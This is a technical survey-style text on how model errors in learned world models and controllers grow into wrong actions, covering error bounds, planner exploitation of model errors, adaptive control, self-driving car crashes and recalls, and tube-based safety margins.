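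Berger and colleagues also compared the rewards predicted in imagined rollouts with those the simulator gave for the same actions, using 1,000 starts from each trained model. The predictions were systematically too high, but they were accurate when the model received new images. The overestimates probably arose because a trained policy does the task well most of the time, so the familiar states towards which the model drifts are also high-reward states. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined rewards, so these overestimates could reinforce behaviour that fails in reality, although the experiments did not measure any effect on learning.

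All of this evidence comes from simulated tasks and one family of models. The case for the attractor is partly qualitative because it relies on two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues call these findings observations rather than definitive results. Some of the measured position error may come from the added decoder, whose accuracy was limited. Selection may also explain part of the fall in disagreement, because the unfamiliar starts were the ones with the most extreme values, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Neither the decoder nor selection explains why the error grew while disagreement fell.

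### Models in which disagreement does track error

Disagreement has been a better guide to error in models that predict a few physical quantities directly, such as joint angles and speeds. Berger and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which it was informative about the error of a whole rollout. They also show an ensemble of this kind for a simulated cheetah, whose predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar start while disagreement rose along with the error. A wrong joint angle probably takes such a model further from its training data, where its members' predictions differ more, while the latent model drifts back towards its data. The comparison is only illustrative, since the two cheetah tasks came from different simulation suites.

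Engineers already use disagreement as a sign of error. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* ends a rollout of its four-legged robot model once disagreement passes a fixed threshold, so that training doesn't use the unreliable part. In a model with an attractor, the same rule could let an inaccurate rollout continue because its disagreement had fallen.

Low-dimensional models are not always reliable either. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, cites Lu and colleagues, who found that penalties based on disagreement tracked true model error inconsistently. Vakalis also calculated the rank correlation between disagreement and error for three other types of latent model on a simulated cheetah. A value of 1 means that disagreement ranks the errors correctly, and 0 means that it gives no information.

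| Model | Situations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PreJEPA | Actions from a policy trained for the task | 0.68 |
| PreJEPA | Random actions | 0.03 |
| TD-MPC2 | Familiar and unfamiliar, mixed | 0.78 |
| LeWorldModel | Familiar and unfamiliar, mixed | 0.42 |

Disagreement can therefore be informative in latent models too, but in PreJEPA it failed on unfamiliar behaviour, where a warning matters most. PreJEPA's rollouts also moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, as the attractor explanation predicts, but they did not pass the full attractor test that Vakalis had set in advance.

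Vakalis tried to correct the problem by adding a measure of distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking for PreJEPA, but the same formula made it worse for the other two models, from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388. Developers would have to retest such a correction for each new type of model.

Accurate reward predictions cannot replace an uncertainty estimate. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the cheetah task and found small reward errors in all of them. The largest had one of the smallest reward errors but predicted the cheetah's motion worst, and it performed poorly when planning. In three LeWorldModel networks, the latent state contained the cheetah's current speed, but the networks predicted the effects of actions on later speed less accurately than if they had predicted no effect. Five PreJEPA networks did better, but their predictions were also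 inaccurate. Vakalis found these errors by running the same actions in the simulator and the model and comparing the results, a test that does not depend on the model's own estimate of its error.

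## How a model error grows into a wrong action

A model that predicts the next step almost correctly can still mislead a planner, because early errors carry forward into later predictions over a rollout of dozens of steps. The planner can make this worse by searching through many plans and picking one whose outcome the model predicts too favourably.

### From one step to thirty

Let e(k) be the gap between the predicted and the true state after k steps of the same actions. At each step the model adds a new error of at most ε, and the system multiplies the existing gap by at most a factor L:

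e(k+1) ≤ L · e(k) + ε

If the rollout starts from the correct state, the gap is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) after k. That series adds up to

e(k) ≤ ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 m and k = 30, the limit is 0.096 m for L = 0.9, 0.30 m for L = 1, where the errors add up, and 1.64 m for L = 1.1. The gap can never exceed 0.10 m for L = 0.9, while the limit for L = 1.1 passes 30 m after 60 steps.

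The actual gap may be much smaller, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But ε has to hold at every state the rollout visits, and engineers usually measure it on recorded data. Once a rollout drifts from those data, its one-step errors may be far larger than the measured ones.

### Feedback, delay and limited actuators

Suppose a vehicle's sideways deviation from its path grows by 10% per step if nothing corrects it, and a side wind missing from the model adds another centimetre:

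x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) + 0.01

If the vehicle starts on the path, the model predicts that it will stay there without steering. If the controller carried out 30 planned actions without new measurements, the vehicle would end up 1.64 m off the path. If the controller instead measures x at every step and steers back by 0.2x, the equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.01, and the deviation stays below 10 cm. Feedback reduces L from 1.1 to 0.9 without changing the model's error.

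Model predictive control benefits in the same way because every new plan starts from a new observation. The end of a 30-step prediction may be off by 1.64 m, but the controller carries out only the first action before replanning. If it replanned every ten steps, the prediction error could reach 16 cm between observations.

Delay can undo this. If the controller reacts to the deviation from five steps ago, the vehicle still settles near its path. With a delay of six steps, the same correction comes so late that the vehicle swings from side to side, a little further each time. A gentler correction would still work at six steps, but with a delay of ten steps or more, no correction proportional to the old deviation can stabilise the vehicle. The controller could use its model and the old deviation to estimate the present one, but over ten steps this estimate may be off by 16 cm.

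Actuators have limits too. If steering can shift the vehicle by at most 5 cm per step, the vehicle can't recover from a deviation of more than 40 cm, because the deviation's natural growth and the wind then add more than the strongest correction can remove. The braking car with the wrong friction value can't recover either, because its brakes are already at their limit.

### The simulation lemma

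A planner predicts states mainly to evaluate plans, so an error in a predicted state matters only if it changes the evaluation. Reinforcement-learning researchers measure the quality of a policy by its value, the expected sum of all future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

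The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, bounds the error in a predicted value. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them correctly, and it never misplaces more than a share δ of the probability of the next state. Then

|true value − predicted value| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

This bound can exceed the largest possible value, which makes it useless. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to double counting. If 1% of the probability goes astray at each step, the original proof has counted 200% of it as lost after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the share that is still correct, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps, and obtain the bound

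1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

| Horizon | Misplaced probability δ | Original bound | New bound | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 100 steps | 1% | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 100 steps | 5% | 495 | 83.2 | 100 |

Nobody can improve on the new bound without further assumptions, because one pair of systems reaches it exactly. In the real system, a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, while in the model it has a chance δ at each step of breaking down permanently. Most real errors have smaller effects, since a robot that slips can usually recover.

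The lemma's measure of error is also too strict for many physical systems. If a model without noise predicts that a robot's hand will be at 50.0 cm and it is at 50.1 cm, the predicted and true distributions do not overlap, so δ is 100%. The new bound then allows an error of 99 out of 100 at a horizon of 100 steps. The formula with L avoids this problem because it uses distances.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic growth in the lemma as the reason some methods use rollouts of fewer than ten steps. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that errors accumulate only linearly, which is the best almost any method can achieve. It argues that the one-step error is the more likely cause, because training does not make that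 error small in the sense the theory requires. The two growth rates are compatible because the largest possible value also rises with the horizon, and the quadratic bound is linear relative to that value.

The lemma compares the predicted and true values of a single policy. A planner that picks the policy with the highest predicted value can lose up to twice as much, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one picked.

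### Model exploitation

Overrating is likely when a planner compares many plans. Suppose it can choose between familiar plans, which all have a true cost of 10, and unfamiliar plans, which all have a true cost of 15. The model's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones, where data are scarce. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest predicted costs are on average:

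| Plans of each kind | Best familiar plan | Best unfamiliar plan | True cost of the plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 10.4 | usually 10 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 or 15, about equally often |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 5.3 | usually 15 |

As the search widens, the predicted cost falls and the true cost rises. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed the same pattern in published latent world models. In one simulated task, a planner had to plan a path through a door between two rooms. It used the cross-entropy method with 300 samples in each of 30 rounds, and the researchers ran its current plan in the simulator after every round. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems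 that an earlier plan had solved.

The tests covered 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems already solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Predicted cost and the distance between the predicted final state and the training data were both about as good as guessing at distinguishing failing plans from successful ones. Some of the failures occurred because the position labels in the data for the two-room task did not match the images.

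Optimism can also come from outside the search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's slopes with planners that sample. With ten-step plans, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19. The paper attributes this to the planners' shared use of a deliberately optimistic estimate of the reward beyond the end of the plan.

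Improving the model may not remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking, in which one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. For systems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that such a pair of policies exists whenever policies can vary continuously, unless the model and reality rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

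The reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before a serious one becomes possible. If c is the largest tolerable reversal, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = [(1 + c) + √((1 − c)² + 4c/δ)] / 2

For c = 1 and a model error δ of 1%, H is 11 steps. Extending H to 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%, a hundred times smaller. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(c/δ).

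### Remedies and how well they work

The oldest common remedy is to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each rollout from a state recorded in the real environment and followed the model for only a few steps. On a simulated one-legged hopper, gradually increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps worked best, but a single step gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a simulated four-legged robot, their method learned as much in 300,000 environment steps as a method without a model did in 3 million.

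Theory was little help in choosing these rollout lengths. Taken literally, one of the paper's bounds implied that the best length was zero, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues justified short rollouts only after measuring how quickly the model's error grew as the policy changed.

Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a policy may then ignore the future. At 20 m/s, a one-second rollout covers 20 m, but the braking car needs 29.1 m to stop even on a dry road. The controller would have to rely on a separate estimate of what happens after the rollout ends.

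Another remedy is to penalise uncertain predictions. In the example with 1,000 plans of each kind, the planner could add twice the standard deviation of the model's error to each predicted cost. The best familiar plan would then have a cost of 8.8 and the best unfamiliar one 11.3, so the planner would correctly choose the familiar plan. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is unreliable, and an ensemble trained only on dry roads would add no penalty on wet ones.

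Pessimistic methods keep a set of models that fit the data and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across them. Some treat every highly uncertain state as a dead end.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether such caution is necessary. Their method, Neubay, learns from recorded data with an ensemble of 100 networks and applies no penalty. It ends a rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they ever do on the recorded data, which typically allows rollouts of 64–512 steps. On 12 simulated walking and running datasets, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, Neubay averaged 80.1. The best cautious method, VIPO, scored 83.6, while MOPO, an early method that uses penalties, scored 70.3 and RAMBO, a pessimistic method, scored 68.9.

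Long rollouts helped because they gave less weight to the policy's estimate of later rewards, which tends to be too high for actions missing from the data. With γ = 0.99, this estimate has a weight of 95% after a 5-step rollout but under 1% after 500 steps. When Ni and colleagues cut rollouts off much earlier, the average score fell to 22.5. With long rollouts, a light penalty barely changed the average, and a heavy one reduced it to 57.4. On one dataset, though, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

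The best cautious methods also had higher averages than Neubay on the other three groups of datasets (64.9 against 28.8 on maze tasks), so caution is still useful. All these scores measure average reward in simulation. Neubay's policy can do well on poor data because it tries unfamiliar actions during operation and learns from the results, but trying unfamiliar actions would be hard to accept in a car.

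For planners that search during operation, Tian and colleagues propose a consistency check. A small network infers the total action that would connect consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions do not match. In the two-room task, this raised the success rate from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. On a robot-arm task with regular replanning, the improvement was smaller, from 70% to 81%. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the world model mainly to judge plans proposed by another component, with only short corrections, which limits how far the search can move towards inputs the model handles badly.

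### The small-gain condition

Some errors grow because the controller's actions cause effects that its model leaves out. For example, a steering command may make a trailer sway, which pushes the vehicle off its path and triggers another steering command.

Engineers can analyse this as two connected parts, the closed loop as modelled and the omitted dynamics. The gain of each part is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a signal. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if

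gain of the modelled loop × gain of the omitted dynamics < 1

Any disturbance shrinks each time it travels round the loop if the gain of the modelled loop multiplied by the gain of the omitted effect is below 1. In the side-wind example with feedback, a steady push of 1 cm per step causes a deviation of 10 cm, so the modelled loop has a gain of 10. It therefore tolerates any omitted effect with a gain below 0.1, including a delayed one.

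The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it depends only on the size of the omitted effect, not its direction. An effect that pushed the vehicle back towards its path by half its deviation would have a gain of 0.5 and fail the condition, although it would help keep the vehicle on its path.

### Rohrs' counterexample

An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters during operation to compensate for model error. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and his colleagues at MIT showed that this adjustment can also cause instability. The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), appeared with an editor's note that the paper had been causing discussion for years.

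In their best-known example, the controller's model describes a machine that takes about a second to respond to a command. The real machine also has much faster dynamics, which die out in a fraction of a second and seem safe to ignore. In the model, the loop stays stable however strongly the controller reacts to errors. On the real machine, the loop becomes unstable once the feedback strength exceeds about 17.

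The adaptation can push the feedback strength past this limit. In a simplified version of such a rule, the strength rises at a rate equal to the square of the measured error, so it never falls. If a small disturbance keeps the sensor reading oscillating by 0.5 in each direction, the square averages 0.125, and the strength climbs from 0 to 17 in a little over two minutes. The continued oscillation makes the controller react more and more strongly, which eventually destabilises the machine.

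Rohrs and colleagues found that two parts of the adaptive loop have infinite gain, so the small-gain condition can't hold, however small the dynamics omitted from the model are.

Later researchers made adaptive control more robust but needed extra assumptions. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, describe most replies from the 1980s and 1990s as qualitative or valid only near certain conditions. Many also required a command signal varied enough to reveal the true parameters. Hussain and colleagues instead use projection, which keeps the adapted parameters within preset limits. They prove that all signals then stay bounded under any command, for a class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs' example. A bounded signal can still be far from its target, and setting the limits takes some knowledge of what the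 model omits. In the simplified example, a cap of 10 would work, but choosing it with confidence would require knowing roughly where the true limit lay.

*Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that one classical type of adaptive controller has a finite gain, then uses the small-gain theorem to show that the controller tolerates some unmodelled dynamics.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to nonlinear systems, including those modelled with neural networks. The controller remains stable if the unmodelled part of the system, which includes the network's error, stays below a threshold. A larger network may have a smaller error, but it may also respond more sharply to small changes in its input, which lowers the threshold. For example, if a larger network cut the error from 0.08 to 0.05 but lowered the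 threshold from 0.10 to 0.04, the guarantee would no longer apply, even though the model was more accurate.

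## Road accidents and recalls traced to a wrong internal model

Self-driving cars have hit people and vehicles after acting on wrong estimates of where those people or vehicles were, or wrong predictions of where they would go. The public record is most detailed for three cases. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in December 2023, and a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. In each case, the model error was only part of the cause. A wrong prediction causes harm only if a rule turns it into an action, and other people or safety systems may have had a chance to intervene.

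### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests was approaching at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's log to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

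| Time before impact | Speed | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
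| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. It usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, so after each change the software could not detect that she was moving.

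Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a short history of her positions and still predicted that she would travel along the lane. It could use observed velocity to predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. The internal model therefore had the wrong structure as well as wrong values.

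The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, tracked her until the end and logged no sensor failure, so sensing was not the main problem. There was also time to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 m from the point of impact when 2.6 seconds remained. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 m, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

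The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately. Uber was worried about false alarms, so when an emergency required braking harder than its limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took control. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the speed of impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

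Removing only the one-second delay would have made little difference, because the limits on braking would still have applied and the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. But police calculated that the tyres and road allowed an average deceleration of 0.92 g. Braking that hard from the start, the car would have stopped in just under 21 m, and it had about 22 m left. With even a tenth of a second's delay in the brakes, it would still have hit her, though at a much lower speed.

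The Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to prevent complacency. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so both the model error and human error contributed.

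After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during autonomous driving and put a second operator back in the car. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own claim about one crash that its engineers already knew in detail, and it does not show how well the software would predict other unusual movements.

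### Waymo in Phoenix, 2023

A Waymo car can classify another vehicle correctly and still misjudge its motion. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving improperly in the shared centre turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and the relative speeds were low.

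In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle and does not follow directly behind the vehicle towing it. In a statement that ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reprinted, Waymo blamed the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

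A model that predicts a vehicle will travel in roughly the direction it faces would make this mistake, because the pickup faced one way and moved another. This explanation is plausible but not established. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, and the filing does not include the cars' speeds, the paths they predicted or the planning rule that kept them in the lane. It describes no failure to detect the pickup. The prediction error is therefore better documented than the steps that led from it to a collision.

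Cruise had earlier acknowledged, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), that its software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle. It updated the software in all its affected vehicles on 25 March 2023.

Waymo's recall covered 444 vehicles. The company updated them all between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, before filing the recall in February. It said it had rigorously tested and validated the fix, but the filing contains no test results.

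### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In the Cruise case, the most serious error was about the present state of the world, not its future. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in front of an approaching Nissan, whose driver hit her and later fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes and published a redacted version of its analysis together with a law firm's report (Cruise, 2024).

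| Time from robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event | Software's estimate or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | Nissan hits the pedestrian | Predicts that neither will enter the robotaxi's path |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | Pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | Robotaxi is about to hit her | Detects occupied space, starts to brake and steer |
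| 0 s | 18.6 mph | Front bumper hits her | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | 0 mph | Robotaxi stops with her underneath | Does not track her |
| 1.83 s | starts moving | Robotaxi begins to drag her | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | slowing | Wheel rotations no longer match | Enters a fault mode and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | 0 mph | Robotaxi stops for good | Still does not track her |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but a less urgent stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and the vehicle moved off. Exponent names the software's misidentification of the impact location as the root cause of this movement and the map error as a contributing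 factor.

Cruise's software responded wrongly because its estimate of the woman's position was inaccurate. Unlike in Tempe, misclassification did not determine the response, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian.

Sensing contributed to that error. Just before impact, the car's own body hid all of her except a raised leg from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the collision to the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped in response to a mismatch between its wheels, not to the person under it.

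Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the software had enough other evidence to keep the robotaxi still. It had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, then lost track of her and registered a collision of its own. Koopman thinks the robotaxi should have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. Instead it waited about a twentieth of a second, and the staff connected to it only after it had started to pull over. He also argues that any such system has to cope with map errors, since they are inevitable.

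Experts disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. But it also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough to avoid hitting her. Koopman takes this as proof that stopping in time was physically possible.

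The calculation supports Koopman, with a qualification. The pedestrian landed in the lane just as the last chance to stop was passing. A controller that waited for her to land would have had no time to recognise her, but one that reacted when the Nissan hit her would have had 2.1 seconds. Exponent assumes that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer can be faster. Cruise's software did not use that time because it checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian might cross the robotaxi's path, but did not predict what would happen if they collided with each other.

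Koopman also criticises a rule that let the robotaxi accelerate from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph earlier, while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the acceleration.

Cruise's organisational failings mostly came after the injury. The law firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Nobody from Cruise explained it in those meetings, so regulators did not immediately have a clear account of the injury.

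Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, Cruise accepted that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path. The company said in a statement carried by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that it had developed an update that fixed the problem and installed it on its supervised test fleet. Supervised driving could reveal side effects but was unlikely to include another such collision, so any direct evidence that the fix worked would have to come from simulation or staged tests.

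### Frequency and chance

The number of vehicles in a recall doesn't show how common an error is. In its filing, Waymo listed 100% of the 444 recalled vehicles as having the defect because they all ran the affected software, but only two are known to have hit a towed vehicle as a result.

Estimating a failure rate requires the number of failures, the distance driven and, preferably, the number of times cars met the situation in question. Waymo (2024) reported a total of over 10 million fully autonomous miles. The two collisions count as one unusual encounter, not two independent events, because both cars met the same tow truck within minutes. The filing does not give the number of similar encounters that ended safely.

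Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven over five million miles at the time of the crash. One event in five million miles is statistically compatible with an average of anything from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million, so the driving record is consistent with the estimate but too short to confirm it or narrow it down. The estimate covers only collisions with a risk of serious injury. Wrong predictions that did no harm may be far more common, and they rarely lead to a recall.

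Ordinary driving may not reveal errors in a controller's internal model. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash in Tempe.

It is also unclear whether random variation contributed to either crash. Uber's software logged no system failures, and Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. This makes a breakdown unlikely, but it does not rule out variation from timing or rounding. In Tempe, the pedestrian's classification alternated several times in about a second, possibly because it was close to a decision threshold. In San Francisco, a slightly different view of the raised leg might have changed the estimated point of impact. To test either idea, engineers would have to replay the recorded sensor data many times through the original software. The NTSB and Exponent each reconstructed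 a single run, which does not show how much the outcome could have varied.

The two Waymo collisions come closest to a repeat. Both cars made the same prediction error, which suggests a systematic fault, as one would expect from a wrong model. But two collisions are too few to show that every Waymo car would have hit the pickup.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has since reported a prediction that was wrong and too confident. On 8 April 2025, one of its empty robotaxis was driving in Las Vegas when a passenger car approached slowly from the side. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would move forward. The car stopped to give way instead, and the two collided, but nobody was hurt.

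Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour at speeds over 40 mph. Speed probably matters because a slower car has more time to correct its course once the other vehicle stops. Confidence matters because a planner could rate steering to the right as the best plan if the model gave almost no probability to the other vehicle stopping. Given a substantial probability of a stop, the planner could have looked for an action that was safe whether or not the vehicle stopped. The ensemble trained only on dry roads was overconfident in a similar way.

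The recall covered 270 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2025). Zoox paused operations for several days and developed a software update. To judge the update, outsiders would need to know how often the new software's predictions are correct at each confidence level, especially for cars that approach from the side and stop.

A month later, Zoox reported a state-estimation error that resembles part of the Cruise case. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns software that could lose track of a person right beside the vehicle. The company considers this highly unlikely while the vehicle is moving. Zoox says that if a collision put the person there, a separate system detects the impact and alerts remote staff. This system helps only if the vehicle stays still until the staff have looked.

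Two recalls from 2026 involve other parts of the controller. Waymo reports in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars may slow down but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that could be impassable. The software has already recognised the possible hazard, and the fault lies in the response. Waymo had given all affected vehicles an interim fix by the time it filed. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles whose software may not detect heavy smoke near an emergency scene, so the error arises before the controller makes any prediction.

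## Turning bounds on model error into safety margins

A controller can guard against overconfident predictions, like the one behind the Zoox collision in Las Vegas, without knowing the errors in advance. If engineers can bound the size of the error, the controller can plan to stay further from every limit by a matching margin. The arithmetic for turning a bound into a margin is well established, but finding a bound that holds is much harder.

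### A margin from the worst case

Suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 m of the centre of its path. At each step, wind and model error together push it sideways by at most 0.1 m, and feedback halves the deviation from the step before:

e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.1

If every push goes the same way, the deviation grows from 0.1 m to 0.15 m, then 0.175 m, and approaches

0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 m

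The vehicle can never deviate from its planned path by more than 0.2 m. If the controller plans a path that stays within 0.8 m of the centre, the vehicle therefore stays within 1 m.

The plan must also reserve some steering for corrections. Halving a deviation of 0.2 m means shifting the vehicle by 0.1 m, so if the steering can shift it by at most 0.3 m per step, the planned path can use only 0.2 m of that.

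Errors in the state estimate increase the margin. If the controller's position estimate may be off by 5 cm, its correction, which is half the estimated deviation, may be off by 2.5 cm. This raises the error bound per step to 0.125 m and the limit on the deviation to 0.125/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25 m. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) handles the general case by bounding the estimation error and the control error together.

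### Tubes around a plan

Tube MPC applies the same idea to systems with many variables. The controller plans a nominal path z with nominal actions v, as if there were no disturbances. As *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes, it then adds a correction for the gap between the real state x and the planned one:

u = v + K(x − z)

For a linear system in which A describes how the state evolves and B how actions affect it, the gap e = x − z follows

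e(t+1) = (A + BK) e(t) + w(t)

In the example, A + BK is 0.5. With several variables it is a matrix, and w can be any point in a set W, such as a box or an ellipsoid. Each past disturbance leaves a contribution that feedback has since shrunk and perhaps rotated. The reachable set after i steps contains every gap that these contributions can add up to:

F(i) = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ … ⊕ (A + BK)^(i−1) W

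The symbol ⊕ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other. These sets, placed around the planned states, form a tube that contains the real path. The controller accepts a plan only if the whole tube stays within the limits.

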